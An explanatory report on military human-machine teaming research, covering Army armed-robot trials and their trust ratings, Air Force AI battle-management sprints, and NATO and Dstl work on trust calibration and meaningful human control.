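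In military research, Lyons and a colleague defined how much a machine seems like a teammate partly by whether people see it as altruistic, benevolent and emotive. This gives critics grounds for concern, because it is dangerous to credit software with qualities it lacks. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, nevertheless argue that the social elements of human teams are also central to teams with machines.

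The National Academies committee defended the idea of AI as a teammate without accepting that machines should seem human. It noted that armed forces have long worked with animals, and compared an AI teammate to a search dog that does a job its handler cannot. It considered human-like features misleading, thought people should generally have authority over the AI, and denied that team members must be equal in responsibility. Its main argument for the word "teammate" was that thinking about a team makes designers consider who needs what information and who can take over if a team member fails, whereas they might otherwise perfect the machine in isolation.

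The committee had some stake in the answer, because three of its eleven members, Cooke, McNeese and Erin Chiou, worked on the drone-crew experiments. That is a reason to look closely at the evidence, though it does not make the committee's reasoning wrong. Some of its assumptions about AI are also out of date, including the view that machine learning cannot reason about cause and effect. More capable software strengthens the case for paying attention to coordination, and also makes it easier for people to overestimate what the software understands.

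What people believe about a machine can change how they treat it. In an earlier experiment on the drone simulator, Cooke and colleagues gave 20 teams a human pilot but told half of them that the pilot was synthetic. The teams told this made more suggestions to one another, reported less workload by the last mission and rated the pilot more highly. Most of them later said they had suspected the pilot was human, though the question was leading. People seemed to want more control over the supposed machine but also to like it more, so the result doesn't clearly support either side.

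This experiment compared a supposed human with a supposed machine, so it doesn't show the effect of the word "teammate". Researchers could test that by giving two groups the same software, calling it a tool for one and a teammate for the other, and planting errors. If critics are right, the second group should miss more errors and be less willing to take responsibility for them. If supporters are right, that group should exchange information sooner and recover better from surprises, though both sets of effects could occur together.

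Larger reviews have not resolved the matter. The National Academies refer readers to a review by O'Neill and colleagues, which covered 76 empirical papers and called for more work on how a team's make-up affects its results. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) examined 104 studies from 2015 to 2025 and found the evidence scattered across subjects, definitions and research traditions.

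In *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate*, Bruni et al., who build these systems, call the debate "quite sterile" and propose thinking of the machine as a sidekick, which both does work and helps others do theirs. They have applied the idea to intelligence analysis, aircraft maintenance and missile defence. The word "sidekick" at least makes clear that the machine is subordinate, but it still suggests a loyal character.

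The drone experiments support the claim that crews work better when information reaches the right member before it is needed, which is narrower than either side's position. Designers can build software to send that information whether or not they call the software a teammate. They can also specify which person must check the drone's position and who is responsible for its route. Crews most need these assignments when the software is fluent enough to pass for a colleague.

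## Trials with soldiers and airmen

In the simulated drone crews, the machine failed only when a researcher had planned it or the software crashed, and nobody could get hurt. Trials with serving troops and real equipment add unplanned faults, radio gaps, noise and sometimes live ammunition. The Army Research Laboratory also needed such trials to develop its measures of teamwork. In *Interaction Metrics and Models for Next Generation Combat Vehicle Concepts*, Huang, Cooke and colleagues (2020) proposed ways to track trust, workload and resilience in crews that control robotic vehicles. They had no working vehicle or experienced crew to study, so they relied on earlier research and interviews with two Army majors, and concluded that the measures still needed testing on real teams.

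Researchers give up most of their control when they leave the laboratory. A unit can usually spare only a few crews for a week or two, engineers keep changing the software, and safety officers limit what a robot may do. Each crew meets different faults in a different order, so researchers can't isolate how much any one fault changed the crew's trust. These trials are better for finding problems that no one thought to simulate than for measuring how common those problems are.

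### Wingman: a robot with a gun

The Army's Wingman programme paired two Humvees. One was a robot with a remotely operated gun, and the other carried its crew of five:

- a driver for the crewed vehicle
- a commander, who decided whether to engage a target
- a sensor operator, who searched for targets with a long-range scout sight and measured their distance by laser
- an operator who drove the robot, either with a video-game controller or by marking points on a map for it to follow
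- a gunner, who aimed and fired the robot's gun.

The commander, the gunner and the robot's operator had touchscreens with a shared map, live video and alerts. The software could detect possible targets, follow one that the gunner selected and keep the gun aimed at it. The commander still had to authorise each engagement, and the gunner had to pull the trigger.

The first troops to operate the Wingman system spent a week with it at Fort Benning, Georgia, in October 2018. *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) describes one crew of four cavalry scouts and one of four Marine instructors, with an engineer driving for both. After classroom and simulator training, the crews practised without ammunition, then with blanks, and also fired live rounds. A safety memo prohibited live fire on the move, so the team chocked the robot's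 wheels whenever the gun was loaded. The automatic aiming was not accurate enough to use on the real vehicle, so the gunners aimed by remote control all week, and the exercise tested remote control of a weapon more than autonomy.

Each run had seven engagements worth up to 100 points each, and crews had 50 seconds per engagement to deal with the targets.

| Run | Soldiers (out of 700) | Marines (out of 700) |
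|---|---|---|
| 22 October, no ammunition | 519 | 477 |
| 23 October, live | 306 | 178 |
| 24 October, blanks | 655 | 543 |
| 24 October, no ammunition (two runs) | 672 and 683 | 516 and 601 |
| 25 October, no ammunition | 677 | 579 |
| 25 October, live | 563 | 327 |

Both crews improved between their live runs, and by the last day the soldiers scored slightly higher than the engineering team had in its live demonstration (556). The runs without live rounds were easier because nobody had to hit anything and the commander judged when an engagement was over. The gap between the crews shows little about soldiers and Marines in general, as there was only one crew of each and the soldiers had all passed a similar gunnery test.

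The researchers listed 32 problems from recordings of the crews, and 24 of them were technical faults. The gun misfired, video froze, and a crew lost contact with the robot. In one live run, the gun fired at too high an angle, which led to a ceasefire. In another, it kept firing after the gunner released the safety switch.

Gunners complained that the gun and its camera jumped, and the engineers traced this to a surveillance mode that raised the barrel if the gunner squeezed the grip while the weapon was disarmed. The mode worked as designed, but the designers had not expected crews to disarm the weapon after every engagement, which is standard military practice. A student in a simulator would probably never have exposed the problem, because students don't have this habit.

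Crew members said that losing contact with the robot damaged their trust in it and that the unreliable gun made them feel unsafe. They had good reason to be wary, but Schaefer and colleagues reported comments rather than trust scores, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The crews had the opposite problem with the automatic aiming, which they trusted too much. Both had found it very helpful in the simulator and asked for it on the real vehicle, where it would have given them inaccurate directions. Simulator training can evidently create trust that the real machine doesn't justify. Some participants asked for more varied training because repeating one scenario can make a crew overconfident, and there was a request to practise failures such as a lost radio link.

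### Cadets in the simulator

The laboratory then tried a wider set of trust measures on cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point, using the Wingman simulator. The U.S. Army's *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* (2020) describes crews of three in which cadets drove the robot and fired its gun. The commander was Ralph Brewer, an Army computer scientist who had worked on the Fort Benning trial. The researchers collected questionnaires, gunnery scores, and audio and video recordings, and used wrist monitors to measure heart rate and the skin's electrical activity.

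Despite its title, the release contains no trust scores. The study's purpose was to find possible measures of trust and cohesion, not to establish whether crews had either. The cadets may also have been more confident in the system because an expert on it was in command.

### Good scores and low trust at Fort Carson

In 2020 the Army ran a larger experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, with a platoon and armed robotic vehicles. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) report on 12 of the soldiers in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*. Four operated the crewed vehicles, and eight drove the robots or fired the robots' guns. All 12 rode in modified armoured vehicles with new displays and all-round cameras.

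Four robot crews completed the gunnery course and reached the qualifying score of 70 in 23 of their 28 engagements. Three crews scored at least 600 out of 700. The fourth and least experienced crew scored 299 because it was slow to find and destroy targets.

The same soldiers reported little trust in the equipment. They rated the cameras and related systems from 0 to 100. The robot crews also rated how much they agreed with statements about the robot, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral.

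| Role | Trust in cameras and related systems (0 to 100) | Robot is trustworthy (1 to 7) | Robot is safe (1 to 7) | Robot's autonomous capability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's operator | 25.9 | 1.57 | 1.86 | 1.43 |
| Robot's gunner | 50.6 | 3.50 | 3.67 | 2.00 |
| Crewed vehicle's operator | 52.3 | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
| Crewed vehicle's gunner | 42.9 | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |

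Individual ratings varied widely around these averages, with standard deviations above 30 points for the cameras in every role. The robot ratings are consistent with seven answers from operators and six from gunners, but only eight soldiers held those roles combined, so some people may have answered twice or switched roles.

Soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new technology, even after substantial training. This helps explain how crews scored highly despite low trust. The gunnery scores therefore show that the crews could fight with the equipment, but they are weak evidence that its autonomous functions helped.

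In discussions after the runs, the soldiers explained their caution. The hardware and software were new to them and still in development, they worried about safety and reliability, and the systems may not have made clear why they failed. The robots also had to drive slowly in autonomous mode for safety, which gave operators a practical reason to steer by hand. Brewer and colleagues call the soldiers' trust "less than optimal" but do not report how reliable the autonomous functions were. If the robots were slow and often faulty, the soldiers' trust may have been well calibrated.

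Gunners rated the robot's autonomous capability poorly even though they did not use its autonomous driving. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators had influenced the gunners' ratings. F-16 pilots also formed opinions of the collision-avoidance system from colleagues' stories, and such opinions can spread quickly in a crew that shares one vehicle. Analyzing crew members' questionnaire answers as independent would then count one person's bad experience several times.

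The researchers also transcribed four gunnery runs and counted words by type. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", generally made up 6 to 8 percent of the crews' speech, compared with about 2.7 percent in ordinary writing and conversation. In the run with the lowest score they made up about 4 percent. Brewer and colleagues hope such counts could indicate how well a team is working without interrupting it. But the pattern depends heavily on one bad run, and a crew that is slow to find targets has less to say about seeing them.

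### What became of the Robotic Combat Vehicle

The vehicle trials contributed to the laboratory's Human-Autonomy Teaming research programme, which also ran the crew-interface project for the Next Generation Combat Vehicle. The programme's main practical problem was a shortage of people. A briefing by Lane and Rexwinkle (2023), *Human Autonomy Teaming & the Information for Mixed Squads Laboratory*, contrasts the Abrams tank, which has a crew of four, with future platoons that would have less than one soldier per vehicle, drone or software agent.

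By then the programme had four lines of research: dividing tasks among soldiers and machines as conditions change, letting soldiers retrain a machine in the field, assessing whole teams, and using data from one mission to plan the next. Its new laboratory had 14 crew stations with the same controls as the real vehicle, where a platoon could fight unscripted battles against human opponents. This was a sensible compromise between the simulator and the range, because crews would face opponents who adapt while researchers could still record everything.

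Much of this work was meant for the Robotic Combat Vehicle. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) describes its intended role as a scout and escort for the crewed vehicles that would carry its operators. In 2023 the programme's product manager announced "the official transition for us out of experimentation" and expected a vehicle to be ready for fielding before 2030, according to the U.S. Army's *Army selects four companies for Robotic Combat Vehicle prototypes*.

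The Army cancelled its planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award. In May 2025, Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition* reported that a general had told staff to expect a halt. That August, the Army asked industry for a commercial alternative (Defense Daily, *Army Pursuing New Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle Effort*). It wanted a robot that cost less than $650,000 and could carry more than 2,200 pounds, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

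The Army also began buying commercial self-driving software for existing vehicles. *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* (John, 2025) reports agreements worth about $15.5 million with Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI, whose prototypes were due to reach soldiers for evaluation in May 2026. The Pentagon has since begun to follow Ukraine in using ground robots more widely, although many American designs are more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys (Croxton, 2026, *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*).

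The Fort Carson trust scores apply to prototypes that the Army no longer plans to field, so they are a poor guide to how soldiers will receive the replacements. The methods and some of the practical lessons should still apply, especially practising for a lost link and designing controls around the way crews handle weapons. Soldiers may also need less trust in cheaper robots. A squad can send an expendable robot round a corner without trusting it much, because it loses little if the robot fails, but that reasoning does not apply to armed robots.

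### The Air Force's decision sprints

The Air Force's largest recent trials of human-machine teaming take place in a control room. In the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), air battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them with targets, spend two weeks working beside programmers from industry and the Air Force who build decision aids for them. The Air Force laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing, where its trust psychologists worked until the 2026 reorganisation, helped run all three events in 2025.

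Most of the public results come from press releases. The figures below for the first event are from Henley (2025), *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*; those for the second are from the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*; and those for the third are from Henley's January 2026 release, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Deb Henley works in public affairs for the Air Force wing whose squadron hosted the events.

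| | DASH 1, April 2025 | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide which actions towards an object are possible, permitted and desirable | Choose the best available weapon for a target | Build a plan of action with its supporting forces |
| Development teams | Four from industry, one military | Six from industry, one military | Six from industry, one military |
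| Speed with software | Decisions seven times faster | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Plans in under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people |
| Output | Three times as many valid solutions | 30 times as many options | No figure published |
| Quality | Machine errors on par with human errors | Accuracy on par with people | 97 percent of plans viable for the best software, 48 percent for people |

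American and Canadian battle managers took part in the first event, and British operators joined them in the third. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the series, told SIGNAL Media for *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that the operators in the third event were a mix of junior and senior, officer and enlisted. The releases do not give the number of operators.

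In the first event, the battle managers always worked through one scenario without the software before facing similar ones with it. Practice must therefore account for some of the improvement, though practice alone is unlikely to make crews seven times faster. A fairer test would give half the crews the software first.

In the second event, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An operator who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to check those for a single problem. In one case, 70 percent of a program's recommendations were valid before a proposed correction. At that rate, about 90 of the 300 would be invalid. The operator could not check every solution in time and would have to rely on the software's ranking, so the accuracy of the top-ranked options would matter far more than the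 total number.

### Where the 97 percent came from

In its release on the third event, the Air Force claimed that 97 percent of the machines' plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of people's. This comparison exaggerates the machines' advantage, because Ohlund attributed the 97 percent to the best of the machine solutions, while the 48 percent describes typical human planning.

Henley does not report how many plans each side produced, who judged them, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. People spent 19 minutes on each plan, so they may have produced very few, which would make their 48 percent imprecise. The simulation could not fully model weather, so staff introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. The organisers watched for invented or irrelevant answers from language models and saw none.

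Even if the gap is real, it measures the software's plans before operators chose among them. The performance of the human-machine team depends on those choices. Operators might have caught the few bad plans, approved them with the rest, or rejected good ones.

### Trust in the sprints

The 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance, workload and teaming in the second event, and may also have asked about trust. But the releases on the three events contain no trust scores and no count of the wrong recommendations operators accepted. Henley described the gain in confidence at the first event as "anecdotal". The release on the third event reported that trust "steadily increased", but the evidence it gave was comments from one participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who had begun as a sceptic. She called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and said they had increased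 her trust because they were a good starting point.

Nguyen described the output as useful but unfinished, which may indicate calibrated trust. One comment cannot show whether other operators edited the plans as carefully, or whether they would still do so after a month of mostly good plans.

The organisers already write the scenarios and assess the answers, so counting how often participants accept the software's bad plans would take little extra work. They would need to plant bad plans, however, because software that is right 97 percent of the time makes too few errors of its own for a useful count.

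Such a count is needed more as the software does more of the sorting. Ohlund distinguished a human "in the loop", who helps to build the decision, from one "on the loop", who makes the final choice from recommendations that the computer has already sorted and ranked. A person gives approval in both arrangements, but the person on the loop may never see a good option that the software discarded. A test of whether operators catch bad recommendations would not detect that kind of error.

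### The 2026 events

In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools from the first three events in a larger experiment called MASH (the M stands for "Multi"). *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that Space Force personnel joined the battle managers and both groups had orders to stress-test the software's logic and identify its limits. This change was useful for trust research because operators who look for a tool's errors are more likely to learn where it fails.

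Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier one tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they could finish five or six in that time. By then the crew also had a week of practice, and developers had been improving the software throughout. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way but that early trends showed much faster decisions.

Another DASH event followed in July. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Elizabeth Frost, who led the Air Force laboratory's part in the event, said that a well-designed human-machine team can "effectively free up an operator's cognitive resources". The release gives no figures for this effect and no measure of trust. Freed attention is valuable if operators use it to check the software, but they could also take on more tasks and check less.

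Ohlund wants future events to pose ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These would be more like war, but they would make it much harder to measure how often operators accept recommendations they should refuse, since no one could say for certain which ones those were. That is one reason to run the planted-error test first, while the problems still have right answers.

### Flying with autonomous aircraft

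The same gap matters more when the machine is an aircraft flying beside the operator's own. In the drone wingman studies by Lyons and by Scielzo and Lin, pilots used simulators, where a missed error could not cause a real collision. Flight trials with crewed and autonomous aircraft add that danger, along with real manoeuvring and unreliable radio links. Safety rules will probably prevent the autonomous aircraft's worst failures in these trials, much as the wheel chocks did at Fort Benning, so researchers will still need simulators to test how pilots respond to such failures.

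Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that making Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Comfort is a poor target for a flight trial, because a pilot can be comfortable with an aircraft that is about to make a mistake. A trial that records only whether the autonomous aircraft followed its orders has the same weakness. Researchers would learn more by recording when the pilot checked or overruled the aircraft and whether it needed correcting. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme has already tracked pilots' eyes and their use of the controls, so recording when they check or overrule the aircraft is feasible.

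## British and NATO research, from trust to human control

The soldiers at Fort Carson could steer a robot by hand if they did not trust it to drive itself. British and NATO researchers also began by studying trust, but over the past decade many have turned to whether people can still shape what a machine does and answer for the result. Measuring trust does not settle this, because a soldier may completely trust a robot that they have no means of stopping, or distrust one that has a working stop button.

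### How a NATO task group works

NATO's Human Factors and Medicine panel gives each of its activities a number. HFM-247, for example, is a task group, and HFM-300 is a symposium. Countries choose to use their own national resources for this joint research for a fixed period, according to the opening pages of NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025). In practice, task group members spend three or four years comparing studies that their governments have already paid for.

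HFM-247, which ran from 2014 to 2018, is an example of this. NASA's technical update to the group reported progress on four NASA goals. The first was a conceptual model of human-autonomy teaming, in which automation communicates with operators in terms of goals and shows the reasoning behind its recommendations. NASA expected this to raise trust where trust was appropriate and lower it elsewhere, so operators could focus their supervision where the automation needed it. The second was to test those ideas. NASA would have had reasons to do this work anyway, and the group gained a tested concept without having to fund an experiment.

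A task group can identify problems that laboratories in several countries share, or agree on terms so that one country can use another's results. It would struggle to settle a disputed finding. If a British team tests a planning aid on officers and a Dutch team tests a search robot on students, their results could differ because of the people, the machine or the task. Finding out which would require repeating one experiment in both countries, with separate funding. The joint report is also likely to omit subjects that no member government has paid to study. These groups are therefore more likely to produce frameworks and catalogues of methods than estimates of how large an effect is.

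### Machines as collaborators

An earlier group, HFM-170, dealt with supervising several vehicles. HFM-247 then treated the machine as a collaborator whose share of the work could change during a mission, and listed continuous trust calibration as unfinished work.

Calibrating trust is much harder when it must be done continuously. Suppose a drone recognises vehicles correctly 95 percent of the time in clear weather and 60 percent of the time in fog. An operator who has learned the average will trust it too little in clear weather and too much in fog. To stay calibrated, the operator must notice the fog, know that it affects this drone, lower their trust before the next decision, and raise it again when the fog lifts. The live ratings in Hartzler's drone experiment were one attempt to capture such changes.

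In 2018 the panel held HFM-300, a symposium on human-autonomy teaming that drew more than 160 researchers. Robert Taylor of Dstl, who had earlier worked on the PACT system of pilot authority, wrote its assessment. Over the following years, the panel shifted its main effort to meaningful human control.

### Why the question changed

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from arms control. Article 36, a British campaign group, began using it in 2013 to describe what people should keep when machines select and attack targets. In 2019, the countries discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Trust research did not directly address that concern, since an operator's trust can be perfectly calibrated even when nobody can be held accountable for an attack.

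The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the idea more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which sets two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, "tracing", requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

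The Patriot shootings of 2003 fairly clearly fail the first condition. The people who deployed Patriot had every reason to spare friendly aircraft, but its classification of the Tornado did not respond to the aircraft being friendly. Whether the shootings meet the second condition is harder to judge, since the crew had a veto but lacked the expertise to use it, and the designers and trainers were far removed from the decision. Someone could have been held responsible, but it is doubtful whether any one person had the understanding the condition requires.

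In *An Exploration of Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Systems and the Challenges of Achieving It* (2019), Boardman and Butcher of Dstl argued that a person in the decision process has control only if they have real freedom to choose, an adequate understanding of the situation and the system, time to act, and some means of changing what the system does. A shortage of any one can undermine control even when the other conditions are met. For example, a crew has very little control if it understands its system thoroughly but has two seconds to respond, or if it has ten minutes but no idea how the system reached its answer.

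Research on situation awareness and transparency had already studied several of these conditions as influences on performance. The new question was whether they were met well enough for a person to be fairly described as in control. The panel took up this question first in HFM-322 and then, over four years, in a task group called HFM-330.

### Three questions about control

HFM-330's report was released on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. Nordic Defence Sector's summary says that the report starts from broad agreement that future battlefields need meaningful human control, but much less agreement on what it involves in practice. The group describes control as belonging to a larger system of people, organisations and technology, rather than as a simple attribute that a machine has or lacks.

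NATO's report distinguishes forms of human control by when people exercise it, who they are and what they act on. One of its scenarios concerns an armed ground robot in a tunnel. The table uses invented answers to show how these distinctions might apply to such a robot.

| Question | One form of control | Another form of control |
|---|---|---|
| When? | In real time: the operator halts the robot as it approaches a doorway | In advance: the commander orders the robot to hold fire if it loses its radio link |
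| By whom? | One person: the operator approves each shot | Several people: the commander sets the area, a technician loads the map, and the operator approves each shot |
| What? | Direct: the operator aims the gun | Indirect: the commander closes one branch of the tunnel to the robot |

A tunnel is a good test of human control because rock blocks radio. The ladder of authority describes what happens when the machine consults its operator, but this robot's operator may be out of contact when a decision is needed. If the link fails just before the robot meets someone in the dark, the only human control left is what was set in advance, such as an order to hold fire whenever the link is down.

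Advance control gives the commander more time to decide but less information, because the decision comes before the commander knows what the robot will find. Suppose the order instead permits fire at anyone carrying a weapon, and the robot meets a civilian holding a metal pipe. The commander chose the rule freely and with plenty of time, but without knowing the one fact the decision should have depended on. Advance control works best where the commander can predict what the robot will meet, and in war that often depends on luck.

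The type of AI also affects which forms of control are available. The report distinguishes planning and search algorithms, deep learning, generative AI, and AI spread across several machines. An engineer can program a forbidden area into a route planner as a rule it cannot break. A generative model may misinterpret or fail to follow a written instruction, so the same order from a commander gives less control over it than over the route planner.

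### Seventeen methods and a bowtie

HFM-330 proposed 17 methods for achieving human control. Jurriaan van Diggelen of TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, chairs several NATO groups on the subject. In a paper with three co-authors, he divides the work into analysis, design and evaluation, and treats control as something that several people exercise over a long period, including before an operation begins.

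For the tunnel robot, analysis would identify which decisions have moral weight. Choosing which wall to drive along probably has none, but firing does, and entering a chamber where people are sheltering might. Design would then divide these decisions between the operator and the robot, and evaluation would test whether the operator had the influence the designers intended. The order matters because a team that starts with an existing control panel may focus on improving the firing button and never ask who decides which chambers the robot enters.

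One design tool is the team design pattern, a reusable description of who does what in a team of people and machines. In one pattern, the robot proposes every action and the operator decides. In another, the robot searches alone until it detects a person, then hands over to the operator. Both could count as level 5 on the ladder for the decision to fire, but they place very different demands on the operator, who in the second pattern may have had their attention elsewhere for 20 minutes. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) proposes using levels of automation and team design patterns together as a shared language. This would help describe a division of work that changes with the situation, a problem HFM-247 had left open.

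HFM-330 also uses a bowtie-shaped map organised by scale. It starts from a small system of people and machines and widens to include combinations of systems, organisations, societies and the global environment. The map is meant to balance the local and wider views. It differs from the bowtie diagram used in safety engineering, which shows the causes of an accident on one side and its consequences on the other.

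Suppose the tunnel robot gives its operator three seconds to veto a shot, and it kills a civilian. At the narrowest level, the operator failed to press a button, and the obvious remedy is a longer delay or a louder warning. At a wider level, the operator may have been watching two other robots at the time. The next level is the army, which perhaps trained its operators in empty tunnels and accepted three seconds because the contractor had tested that delay. The widest level is a society whose law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and which presumably expects its army to buy equipment that allows this. Wider levels can also influence narrower ones. If a court or a parliament decides that three seconds is too short, the army may change its requirement, and the operator eventually gets more time.

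Hawley's inquiry into Patriot followed much the same steps without the bowtie diagram. The diagram is useful because it makes those steps harder to skip, especially before an accident, when nobody has yet ordered an inquiry. It does not show how to calculate how much each level contributed, so two careful analysts could draw the same diagram and still blame different people.

The 17 methods have a similar limitation. A programme office choosing among them would want to know which ones find the most serious problems and how much they cost to apply. Separate teams could test this directly by applying different methods to the same system and comparing what each team missed, but task groups are poorly equipped to run joint experiments of this kind.

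### Speed, and the return of trust

In 2024 the panel extended the subject to information warfare with the symposium HFM-377. Human control is difficult here because there may be no single act, such as firing a shot, for a person to approve. If software drafts 600 replies an hour to an enemy's false claims, one person approving them all has six seconds for each. Such approval would be close to a formality, and any real control would have to come from earlier decisions about which claims to answer and what the software may assert. In its summary, NATO warned of human factors becoming "the first victim of speed (again)" and called for more research on how people and AI interact and for robust ways to evaluate human control.

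One of the papers, *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, builds on HFM-330's work and uses the word "involvement" in preference to "control". It lists the usual reasons for involving people: performance, resilience, safety, legality, and the ethical commitments of the organisations and states concerned. These reasons can call for different arrangements, so a force that says only that there will be a human in the loop has not specified which role it will train people for. Someone kept for resilience, to take over when the software fails, needs practice at doing the job by hand, while someone kept for legality needs the authority to refuse and the facts on which a lawful decision depends.

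Trust was still a topic at the same symposium, where Barrett-Taylor and Byrne argued in *A Relational Approach to Trust-Building* that AI depends on relations between many components and is not a single actor. They expected everyone from commanders to logisticians to have to reconsider what it means to trust such an assemblage. This is a problem for questionnaires that ask people to rate "the system". An officer who doubts a recommendation may trust the software but not last week's stock figures, and a single rating cannot separate the two.

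### Dstl's studies of trust and delegation

Dstl continued to study trust as well as control. In 2018 it planned a survey in which military and civilian staff would read scenarios and say when they would trust an AI decision aid. Scenarios let researchers vary one feature at a time, such as the stakes or the time available, without building an aid for each case.

The closest completed study, Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI used in strategic decisions. It used a conjoint experiment, in which participants judge invented systems whose features vary at random. If systems with and without human oversight are otherwise alike on average, the difference between their ratings estimates how much oversight matters. Lushenko found that the officers' trust depended on a combination of technical, operational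 and oversight considerations.

This makes it harder to treat control as a replacement for trust, because officers consider oversight when they decide whether to trust a system. If the words "a human approves each action" raise trust whether or not that human has time to think, a weak form of control could produce unjustified confidence. Testing whether the oversight justifies that trust requires a trial with a working system, because a conjoint experiment can only measure how the words affect trust. The officers were also an elite group imagining decisions at the highest level, so their answers are a poor guide to how far a corporal would trust a robot.

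A Dstl scientist also worked with Hadlington, Karanika-Murray and other colleagues on focus groups with 20 people in Britain about AI in defence. Themes included the role of humans and the difference between trusting AI and trusting the organisation that uses it. Twenty people cannot represent national opinion, but the second theme fits the wider view of control, because people who cannot inspect a military system have to judge the institution behind it.

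In October 2025, Dstl worked with DARPA on trials of sorting casualties when there are too many to treat at once. Dstl chose situations with no correct answer. One factor it examined was "merit focus", or how far a casualty's own conduct should affect who gets treated. The hope is that medics will become confident enough to delegate some decisions to AI that follows the principles of an experienced medic, so that more people get treatment sooner.

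Calibration can't be calculated for these cases because they have no agreed wrong answers to count. Researchers can instead observe whether medics delegate, and whether they delegate more readily to software that shares their priorities. That would be informative, but it would measure agreement rather than calibration, since a medic with poor priorities might readily delegate to software that has the same ones.

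Delegation of this kind is also a form of advance control, because the main decision is whose principles the software will follow. A medic who knowingly makes that choice before the casualties arrive is accountable for it. Responsibility is much less clear when a supplier has made the choice and the medic sees only a ranked list of patients.

Dstl has also run trials with the defence company QinetiQ under the name HATAS. QinetiQ's *The role of trust in teaming humans and machines* reports that users saw considerable merit in adaptive autonomy, in which tasks pass between operator and machine as the situation changes. It suggests that this would give humans control when life-or-death decisions have to be made quickly. Handovers are hardest at those moments, because the operator must work out what is happening before acting. Users' approval is encouraging, but a better test would be how often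 they make the right decision in the first seconds after a handover.

### Can anyone measure control?

Human control suits lawyers' concerns better than trust does, because it covers what a person was able to do and what they can fairly answer for. It is also harder to measure, because it depends partly on what the operator could have done but didn't, such as stopping an attack they chose to allow. And if control is spread among a commander, a technician and an operator over several months, a single simulator session cannot capture all of it.

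The NATO groups reply that control can be studied even if it is not a single quantity. Van Diggelen's approach makes control an aim at every stage, with evaluation as one part of the work, and HFM-330's catalogue offers different methods for different needs. This answer is reasonable, since safety engineers also work without a single measure of safety, but it is incomplete. HFM-377's call for better evaluation suggests that the researchers would agree.

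Parts of control can be measured with methods that the laboratories already use. Suppose researchers plant 100 wrong targets in a simulator, and the robot fires 20 seconds after announcing each one unless the operator stops it. The results might be:

| Stage | Errors still on course to be stopped (of 100) | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Operator looks at the target in time | 90 | 10 |
| Operator recognises that it is wrong | 60 | 30 |
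| Operator sends the stop command in time | 48 | 12 |
| Robot receives the command and stops | 45 | 3 |

By the usual measure, over-reliance is 40 percent, because the operator let 40 wrong targets pass without objecting. But the robot fired at 55 wrong targets. The operator correctly rejected the other 15 but could not stop the robot from firing, and a study of trust alone would have counted them as successes. Failures at different stages also need different remedies. Better explanations might help with the 30 errors that the operator failed to recognise, while the 12 cases in which time ran out need a longer delay or a faster control.

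Researchers would also have to count correct targets, because an operator who stopped everything would score close to 100 on this test and make the robot useless. They could then repeat the test without the commander's advance limits to see how many errors those limits prevented. Evaluators have to rely on audits and judgement for the outer parts of the bowtie, because nobody can rerun ten years of training and procurement to see what those parts contributed.

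Accountability is even harder to test. A test can show that an operator had time and information, but not how much of each an operator needs before it is fair to hold them responsible. Someone has to set that legal and moral standard before the test. Otherwise, a programme with 17 methods to choose from could pick whichever makes its system look best.

Some British researchers think the emphasis on control is mistaken. RUSI's *Trust in AI*, a paper the London defence think tank produced with QinetiQ, calls meaningful human control an inadequate response to AI in military command. It argues for rethinking the human role instead of placing more control over the technology, and says commanders should understand their artificial teammates well enough to challenge them. According to QinetiQ's summary, the hardest kind of trust to establish concerns the organisation as a whole, including how it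 trains people and makes decisions.

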